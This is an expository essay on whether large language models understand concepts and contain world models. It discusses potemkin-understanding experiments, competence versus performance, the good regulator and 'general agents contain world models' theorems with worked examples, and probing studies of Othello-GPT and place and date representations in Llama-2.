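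In their experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each LLM could use the concepts it had correctly defined. It had to say whether an example was genuine, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

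The LLMs failed 40 percent of the time at generating examples and 40 percent at editing them. For classification, the paper gives a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing between two answers. That corresponds to wrong answers a little over a quarter of the time. (The proceedings version prints 0.44 as the overall figure, but its own figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

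In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by ending the third line with "soft", although the first line ended with "out". When the researchers asked whether these words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. It is hard to imagine a person giving all three answers.

The researchers also had LLMs produce examples and then judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time. In another test, LLMs wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, and the grades differed from the expected ones 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because an LLM may also mark its own wrong answers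 as correct.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. The post also regrets that the researchers did not give people the same tasks, though its author guesses that people would make fewer mistakes. (It goes wrong in halving all the reported rates for using concepts, since the paper had doubled only those for classification.)

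Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection by requiring up to four correct classifications as well as a definition. The average share of concepts on which an LLM then answered all ten further questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They consider the gain modest, but getting all ten right is a strict test. A student who got 90 percent of such questions right would get ten in a row right only about 35 percent of the time.

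They reply to the worry about human performance with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but not all of their examples are of this kind. Claude correctly wrote that if my dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers, we are third cousins, but later graded this answer as wrong. Plenty of people who know what a cousin is would hesitate over this question, so the mistake is weak evidence of a misunderstanding.

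The experiment gives us good reason not to credit an LLM with a concept merely because it can define the concept. It gives us much less reason to doubt evidence from difficult uses of a concept. A correct definition is supposed to be evidence that the LLM can use the concept, and an LLM that proves a new theorem about prime numbers has already shown that it can.

Several later tests bear on whether the problem persists. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study in the video game Minecraft, found that the gap in applying knowledge is "rapidly shrinking" in leading models, while their difficulty in identifying what they need to find out is becoming relatively more important. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found nearly the opposite of the potemkin pattern. LLMs noticed when a term appeared in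 the wrong context but could not reliably judge definitions, so definitions are not always easier for them than usage.

Self-assessment also remains weak in at least one setting. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) evaluated leading models on invented physics, such as a world in which force equals mass times velocity. In trials where a model had made an earlier mistake, it overlooked the mistake at least two-thirds of the time. The three worlds had only 6, 9 and 15 such trials, so the exact rates mean little.

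*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) found that models often answered questions about physical events correctly even when they failed some of the subtests on perception and physics that success should depend on. The paper concludes that the models used shortcuts. The subtests might also have lacked construct validity, meaning that they did not measure the abilities the models used.

### Competence and performance

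Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance can be a poor guide to competence, since a student can do well by cheating or badly because of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction.

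In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) think that researchers are usually quick to explain away an LLM's success and slow to explain away its failure. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit auxiliary oversight, because researchers overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

One of Hu and Frank's examples concerns grammar. An LLM asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence has to make an explicit judgement about language and answer in the right format. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, and often found better results, because the models were sensitive to the grammar but had trouble answering the question about it.

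Different test conditions can also make the scores of people and machines hard to compare. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large language models did as well as people or better.

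A system's test score can also depend on how much time it has to compute. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" when it was allowed few internal steps and "glow sticks" when it was allowed more. A researcher who had allowed only a few steps might have concluded that the model did not understand how things fit into containers.

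These explanations can become excuses. LLMs that do well on letter analogies do worse when researchers scramble the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which LLMs do badly without tools. We can reasonably accept such a reply if the LLM succeeds when given a counting tool. Otherwise, a defender could attribute every failure to some obstacle, just as a sceptic could attribute every success to memorisation.

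An obstacle can make failure much weaker evidence that the test-taker doesn't understand. With the invented numbers, when a person fails the test, the probability that they understand drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Now suppose that an unfamiliar format causes an LLM that understands to pass only half the time, while one that doesn't understand passes 5 percent of the time. If an LLM fails under these conditions, the probability that it understands is still about 34 percent.

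### Equal standards

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that an LLM lacks real competence whenever it works differently from a human. They would credit an LLM with competence at addition even if it used an unfamiliar method, as long as the method worked for all numbers. They would not credit a table of memorised sums with that competence.

Millière and Rathkopf come closest to disagreeing directly with Maudlin here. All three reject the lookup table and care about how a system produces its answers. But Maudlin's phrase "appropriately similar" leaves open which similarities matter. He could agree with Millière and Rathkopf if he means generality and flexibility. If he means a human kind of process or history, he needs to explain why a different process that worked just as generally would not count. It is difficult to see what that explanation would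 be for understanding addition.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, ask for "consistent goalposts" in judging LLMs and humans. They object to dismissing an LLM as "just" a next-token predictor without saying what ability it therefore lacks. They argue that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet nobody concludes that we are "just next-child producers" who cannot think. They also say that critics who attribute LLMs' answers to memory often provide no evidence of how much the models rely on it, and forget that people rely on memory in reasoning tasks too.

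They say they offer no positive argument that LLMs think. Consistency also doesn't require ignoring new information. A school that finds an applicant's work online and then checks it for plagiarism is applying the same standard as before. It would be inconsistent to check only applicants from one country, or to treat every mistake by a machine as proof that it doesn't understand while excusing human mistakes as carelessness. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging others against an inflated picture of human competence. In tests of grammar, for example, a researcher might require near-perfect accuracy from LLMs while ignoring people's errors.

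### The costs of crediting too much and too little

Salvaggio worries mostly about misplaced trust. People may ask an LLM questions that require judgement because they assume its fluent answers come from judgement. A lonely person may feel consoled by it while becoming more isolated. If institutions make the same assumption, he thinks, their decisions will become disconnected from the process in which people compare views and question each other's reasons.

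Crediting machines with too little can also do harm. Hussain and colleagues point to algorithm aversion, the well-documented tendency to rely on human advisers even when an algorithm is equally good or better. A patient could get a worse diagnosis because of it. People who are convinced LLMs only shuffle words may also take too few precautions against what LLMs can do.

Suppose you should rely on an LLM for some task only if it understands the subject. Let G be the benefit of relying on it when it does, and L the loss from relying on it when it doesn't. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if

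P(U) > L / (L + G)

The threshold is 75 percent if the loss is three times the benefit, and 95 percent if the loss is nineteen times the benefit. A hospital choosing drug doses should therefore ask for much stronger evidence than a student who wants ideas for a proof and will check every line, even if both think the LLM is equally likely to understand.

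## Whether general competence requires a world model

Step 2 of the argument for machine understanding is the inference from good performance to an internal world model. This inference would be much safer if such performance required a world model. Two theorems, from 1970 and 2025, seem to prove that it does for large classes of systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view, with the slogan that the world is its own best model.

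### Looking instead of remembering

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) defended a way of building mobile robots called the subsumption architecture. Layers of simple behaviours connect the robot's sensors fairly directly to its motors. One layer turns the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander, and a third may send it towards something in the distance. No layer holds a map of the room, which would need correcting whenever someone moved a chair. Instead, the robot keeps sensing its surroundings and so detects the chair in its new position.

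Brooks objected to the belief in traditional AI that a system needs an objective model of the world, made up of separate things that it identifies and tracks over time. He did not reject every kind of internal representation, and *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title as one of his papers, quotes his complaint that critics thought he did. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, considers Brooks's approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

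An agent can observe only what is already there. Craik's engineer wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds the bridge. A robot at the top of a staircase can see the edge, but not what will happen if it drives on. If its designers give it a reflex that stops it at edges, it needs no model of falling. But each reflex covers only some cases, and it is much less clear that an agent could pursue many different goals by reflex.

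### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People often cite the title as if it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness, but "entirely" grants that regulation requires an internal model.

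In Conant and Ashby's setting, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that they minimise its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

where z runs over the possible outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. In practice this means that it has exactly one response to each state of the system, though several states can share a response. Imagine a greenhouse heater that runs at full power on frosty nights, at half power on cool nights and not at all on warm ones. Its settings are a simplified copy of the weather, so in Conant and Ashby's sense the heater is a model of the weather.

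The theorem shows much less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators with no unnecessary complexity, so other good regulators need not be models. It also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, which leaves it nothing to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a fixed response to each state is no evidence of a model, because the response could be the same in every state. Suppose a deep wine cellar stays at twelve degrees as long as its door is shut. The simplest perfect regulator keeps the door shut in all weather, and under the theorem it would still count as a model of the weather.

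Li and colleagues draw partly on Conant and Ashby for their definition of a world model, but they see no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks. They think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can then interpret each of its internal states as a belief about the room, and these beliefs will change consistently as new readings come in. But the observer also decides what counts as good regulation, and the beliefs belong "to the observer as much as to the agent itself". Virgo and colleagues connect this idea to Dennett's intentional stance. The model may also be trivial. The shut cellar door never changes its state, so an observer could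 attribute only one unchanging belief to it. Good regulation alone is therefore almost no evidence of how much a system's model contains.

### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and Abel, with Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt, all at Google DeepMind, start from a more demanding kind of competence, the ability to achieve many different goals in the same environment. They define a "world model" as an approximation of the environment's transition function.

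The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake. It always observes which state it is in, and it always chooses the same action when it has the same goal and history.

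The simplest goals require the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. We can combine such goals into sequences and let the agent choose among several sequences. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger can choose between two sequences of three sub-goals each. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this goal has depth 3.

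The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it only has to meet the condition

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 48 percent of the time. It makes no difference how developers trained the agent or what it consists of.

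Theorem 1 concerns someone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does. From this behaviour alone, they can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

So the agent's behaviour contains a model of its environment. The model's guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve deeper goals.

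### Reading a probability from the agent's bets

The vacuum cleaner is in front of a doorway with a raised sill. Each time it drives forward, it has a probability P of getting over the sill into the next room. P is 0.7, but we don't know this and want to find out. We give the vacuum cleaner a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can beep and then get over the sill at most k times in ten attempts, or it can flash its light and then get over the sill more than k times in ten attempts.

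After each attempt it has to return to the doorway, which it can always do eventually because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. It can't influence how the attempts turn out. So if it carries out the routine properly, the only decision that affects its chances is whether to beep or flash, which is a bet on the number of successes.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
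|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as we raise k from 6 to 7. This suggests that P is about 0.7, or seven successes in ten. The published algorithm subtracts half a success and returns 0.65. Any P between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the agent switch at the same place, so ten attempts give only an approximation.

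An imperfect agent may sometimes make the worse bet, but only when it is nearly as good as the better one. At k = 7 the worse bet wins 38 percent of the time and the better one 62 percent, which makes the worse bet 62 percent as good as the better one. An agent whose δ is less than 0.38 can't make it. With a hundred attempts, the two bets would be almost equally good at several values of k. The agent could switch at any of them, which is why the possible error grows with δ.

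A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because the first action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two more, first to reach the doorway and drive forward, and then to get the required result. We can reconstruct the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state.

### How accurate the model has to be

The error bound shows what this competence guarantees in particular cases.

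| P | δ | n | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 201 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 401 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 24,751 | 0.001 |

If an event happens half the time, 25 attempts (n = 51) are enough to determine its probability to within about 0.11. With 100 attempts (n = 201), the error is half as large.

The third row is more surprising. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet it must contain a fairly accurate model if it never does worse than that on any goal of depth 401 or less. With this many attempts, a bet that is wrong by a wide margin almost never wins, so even this agent has to avoid such bets.

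For rare events, the maximum error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the maximum error at n = 51 is about 0.022, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still make every bet correctly. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of P would require an agent that can handle goals with nearly 25,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need to know only the more common transitions. But the rare ones often matter a great deal, as when a valve sticks once in a hundred uses.

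### Goals that end at the next step

For n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Theorem 2, which concerns agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action, shows that this isn't a weakness of the proof.

Suppose a robot has to open a door immediately by pressing either a green or a red button. It should press green whether green works 90 percent of the time and red 20 percent, or green works 2 percent of the time and red 1 percent. We can therefore infer from its choice which button is better, but not how well either works. To prove this in general, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could work out even a rough range for any of them from a perfect agent's choices.

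This is consistent with Brooks's view of one kind of competence. A robot that only has to avoid the obstacle in front of it doesn't need a world model. The robot in the doorway does need one, because its sensors show the sill as it is now, not how many of the next ten attempts will succeed.

Whether Theorem 2 applies to an LLM depends on how far away the goal is, not on the fact that the LLM produces one token at a time. For example, developers who train an LLM to repair programs may reward it only at the end of a long series of actions, when the program runs.

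### An experiment in a small world

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. The agents learned from records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents trained for each length. The researchers then used a simplified version of the algorithm, which had access only to the agents' choices.

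| Steps of experience | Average error, goal-depth setting 10 | Average error, goal-depth setting 50 | Average error, goal-depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For scale, if an action has five possible outcomes, their probabilities average 0.2. Agents with more experience could achieve deeper goals, and the researchers recovered better models from them. When the researchers asked any one agent about deeper and deeper goals, the recovered model improved less and less, presumably because it was limited by what the agent had learned.

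The method recovered the transition function with a low average error from agents that did well on average, even though they did not meet the theorem's conditions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the error bound useless. The recovery is the most encouraging result because real agents are uneven in the same way.

However, the experiment has a serious limitation as evidence about step 2. The researchers had built the agents with an explicit world model, which each agent learned from experience and used to choose its actions. They therefore showed that you can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. They did not test whether an agent without an explicit model would acquire one, which is what the dispute with Brooks is about, so support for that claim comes entirely from the proof.

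### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent can choose at random, δ has to be less than one half. An agent that tossed a coin between beeping and flashing would win half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough. We can again find the switching point, this time by watching which bet it makes more often. With N attempts, the maximum error is

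√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, this comes to about 0.21 with 25 attempts and 0.087 with 100. For an agent that never chooses at random, the figures are 0.11 and 0.056. So choosing at random can hide some of an agent's knowledge, but the agent still needs that knowledge.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the vacuum cleaner receives no sensor input. According to Cifuentes, its best behaviour still reveals P. After the first action it can move at random, since it will eventually be at the doorway and drive forward, and it can continue like this until it has made all ten attempts. The only information it needs is which bet is better, and it may achieve its goal without ever detecting that it has done so.

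This result depends on stating the goals in terms of where the robot is. If we state them in terms of what it observes, and everything looks the same to it, the best behaviour no longer depends on P, so we can't recover P. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if speed counted, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

The blind robot shows how much the proof depends on its choice of goals. These goals are practically questions about probabilities, put in the form of tasks. An agent that can win bets about how often every action will have every possible result unsurprisingly contains information about those results. The more interesting claim is that an agent must be good at such bets to be generally competent. That is true by definition if competence covers all goals of a given depth, but less obvious if it covers only the things people actually want done,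 such as cleaning the kitchen, which may depend on only a few of the probabilities.

A further theorem in the same paper uses simpler goals. The goal with ten attempts covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only goals that offer two sequences, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. With P = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 34 percent and a single failure has a probability of 30 percent, so the robot should aim for the successes. If the goal requires four successes in a row, their probability is only 24 percent, so the robot should aim for the failure. These two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72. Choosing between two short plans is much more like an ordinary task than betting on a total, so this theorem is more relevant to real agents.

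### New goals and new circumstances

A transition function doesn't have to include every fact about causes. Suppose a room has a fan and a curtain, and the curtain moves whenever the fan runs. The robot can achieve any goal in this room if it can predict how likely each combination of fan and curtain states is after each of its actions. It doesn't have to represent whether the fan moves the curtain or the curtain turns the fan. But if someone ties the curtain back, a robot whose model has the curtain turning the fan will wrongly predict that the fan will stop.

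Richens and colleagues summarise an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) as showing that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They conclude that adapting to new circumstances requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in familiar ones. The transition function contains some causal information, because it includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but they leave open how much causal knowledge their agents need.

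The distinction matters for step 3 of the argument, because success at many tasks in one unchanging setting doesn't guarantee a model that captures causes. Success after someone has altered the setting is better evidence of such a model. Even a causal model could be a long list of separate causes and effects, so neither theorem shows that an agent must have found compact laws like Newton's.

### Whether any LLM meets the conditions

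Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes tested an LLM, and it would be hard to show that one meets the theorem's conditions in the real world. The world changes over time, and many changes are permanent. The proof requires that an agent can return to an earlier state and try again, which an LLM can't do after deleting the only copy of a file. An LLM also usually has information about only a small part of the situation it is working in.

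The condition on δ is even more demanding, because it has to hold for every goal the proof uses. If the agent always fails on even one achievable goal, the bound is useless. LLMs have very uneven abilities, as GPT-5.2's scores in the two mathematics contests showed. The experiment with 20 states suggests that good average performance may be enough, but nobody has proved this, and those agents had explicit models.

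What people now expect of a generalist agent, as Zhu describes it, differs from the theorem's setting in another way. The agent has to work in many environments, such as different homes or offices. Nobody tells it exactly how each one works, so it has to learn by acting. An agent new to a game can't bet well on its first move, however intelligent it is. Theorem 1 applies at best to what the agent can do after it has explored. Richens and colleagues themselves say that agents will have to learn some things as they work in environments that nobody can model in advance.

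Researchers could test an LLM directly by letting it explore a small simulated world, offering it pairs of short plans and using its choices to estimate the world's transition probabilities. If the estimates were accurate, the LLM, together with any memory it used, would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. The prompt should not state the probabilities, because the LLM could then copy them.

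Even without such a test, the theorem helps step 2 by suggesting why training might produce world models that nobody designed. Training that reduces an agent's failures across enough different tasks must also give it information about how its environment works. Richens and colleagues think this could explain why LLMs succeed at tasks they weren't explicitly trained on. They also conclude, less optimistically, that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it has to act in.

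If a collection of heuristics is good enough to meet the theorem's conditions, it contains a world model in this sense. Critics who attribute an LLM's success to heuristics and deny that it contains a world model should therefore expect it to fail on some goals with several steps, and they can look for those failures.

### A model that the agent need not use

Step 2 is the claim that a system predicts from an internal model. Theorem 1 shows only that an outsider who knows the agent's goals can work out a model from its choices. An agent that plans uses a model and a goal to work out what to do, whereas Richens and colleagues use the goal and what the agent does to work out the model. That they can do this doesn't show that the agent ever planned. Similarly, someone who knows how fast trains travel can work out the distances between stations from a railway timetable, but passengers and station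 staff use the timetable without calculating any distances.

Richens and colleagues write that the theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but does not prove that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. They also decline to make "deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows about its environment".

A large enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem too, because a policy is just an assignment of actions to goals and histories, and a table can store any such assignment. For the goals in the proof, the table needn't be very large. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten values of k for each, the table would need 20,000 first moves, plus 400 entries that give the next action on the way from any state to any other. A cheap computer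 could store all this and count the attempts. We could estimate every transition probability from the table's first moves, although the table never calculates one.

The table contains the information, because whoever filled it in had to know which bets were better. But an agent that relies on the table can't use that information for any other purpose. The table would have no entry for a new kind of goal, such as crossing the room with the fewest failed attempts, whereas an agent with a usable model could work out a plan. Richens and colleagues call an accurate world model a powerful tool because it can guide an agent towards any well-defined objective. That is true if the agent can consult the model, which the theorem does not guarantee.

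The true transition function can differ from what an agent takes it to be. Theorem 1 recovers the true one because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own view of its environment if we assumed instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model. A robot that consistently overestimated its chances at the sill would switch bets too late, and we would recover the mistaken probability. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

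The theorem shows that any agent that meets its conditions contains information about how its environment changes. Brooks could accept this and still deny that the agent needs a separate, explicit model that it consults before it acts. If a neural network meets the conditions, the information must be somewhere inside it, because the network computes its choices from its weights and inputs. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what form the information takes and whether the network uses it.

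## What researchers find inside trained networks

An LLM processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called its internal activity, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B. Each layer updates these numbers, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. The numbers have no labels, so even if a network contains a world model, researchers can't see it just by reading the numbers.

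Researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one chosen fact from the activity. To find out whether the robot vacuum cleaner's network encodes its position, they would record the activity at thousands of known positions and fit a formula that turns activity into position. They would then test the formula on recordings they had held back. The simplest probes are linear,

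ŷ = W h

where h is the list of numbers, W is a table of weights that the probe learns and ŷ is its guess.

Even a simple probe might succeed by computing the robot's position itself, so researchers also run controls, such as training the same probe on a network with random weights. Later layers may also ignore the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the network's activity until the probe reports the hall when the robot is in the kitchen, then check whether the robot turns as it should in the hall.

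### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known use of this method involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. So you can't tell whether a move is legal without knowing who holds which squares, and a disc placed early in the game may have changed colour several times.

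Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The network never received a board or the rules, or even the information that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice in new games was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

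They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of squares. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe never got below 25 percent. The probe is therefore unlikely to have computed the board state by itself, since it could then have done so with the random network too.

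The researchers took 1,000 positions and changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. If the edited board allowed nine legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's nine most probable moves. They counted an average of 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, the network's moves would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same board. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also takes the place of a legal one, so the edited network made about 60 wrong choices in 1,000 positions. Its average was even lower, at 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal game could produce, which it can't have learned from its training games.

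*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the discovery with an analogy. An animal has been calling out legal moves in a game you are playing, and next to it you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. The intervention is like moving one seed and hearing the animal's calls change to match.

### A simpler code for the same board

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as holding a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent or nothing. At the best layer these probes got 99.6 percent of squares right, while linear probes for black and white got 75 percent. Othello-GPT has to produce moves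 for both players in turn, so labelling discs "mine" and "yours" lets it treat every turn alike. Converting these labels into colours requires swapping them after each move, which a linear probe can't do.

This answers much of the worry that the probe computes the board state itself instead of reading it from the network, because a linear probe can compute so little. It also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one's own by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" to the network's activity. They counted 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, they counted 0.02.

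Othello-GPT must work out much of the current board in parallel, from the whole list of moves. It can't replay the moves one at a time, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for the board succeeds even on a version with a single layer. Gary Marcus might not count a board worked out this way as a world model, because he wants a persistent representation that a system updates.

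Later work extended the result to larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and closely similar board features across the models. They call this considerably stronger evidence that language models can learn a world model of the game. However, all of these networks were trained on Othello, and a 64-square board with fixed rules is much easier to encode than the subjects people write about.

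### Places and dates in an LLM

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in LLMs trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity at the end of its name. They used the same method to predict historical figures' years of death from their names, and repeated it with four other sets of names, titles and headlines.

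They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.36 for locations within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could score well even if the LLM encoded only which country each place is in. Because the probe is trained on the correct coordinates, it could learn each country's central point and assign it to every place there. The map would then exist only in the probe. To test for this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and tested them on places in that country. On average, the probes put 16 percent of other places closer to a place's true location than they put the place itself, compared with 7 percent when the country was included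 in training and 50 percent by chance. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

They also found single neurons that track location or date. When they set one such neuron in Llama-2-7B to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. This suggests that the model uses the information, though three examples are not many. They describe their result as a basic ingredient of a world model, not a model of causes and change.

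Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this you could get without an LLM. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. It is the same in every sentence, and the only processing of a name is averaging the vectors of its words. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on these vectors and on vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places and people that share a name. The table covers items that have an article vector.

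| Source of the numbers | Places: R² for latitude / longitude | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Places in the same region share languages, institutions and neighbours, so similar words appear near their names. Barenholtz found that names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places to words such as "ucla". None of these words gives a coordinate, but together they narrow down a place's location.

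He also showed that a high R² is weak evidence of a map. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's score. Within countries, predictions from Llama-2 correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though predictions from the word vectors did far worse. When he left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average location.

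Barenholtz doesn't conclude that LLMs lack world models, and his figures partly support the view that they have them. The LLM's typical error on places is less than a third of that of the article vectors, even though the article vectors have the advantage that the place is already identified. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller LLM, only matches the article vectors on R², but its median error is half as large. His comparison does show that we can't infer a map from a probe's success alone.

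*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why such simple vectors do so well. It reports that how often two place names appear together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and that the same holds for dates. It proves that this alone makes word vectors arrange places on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curved line, and it finds similar shapes in LLMs. There may also be little need for a trained probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a few examples to draw an axis through the model's output vectors and recovered meaningful orderings in time and space.

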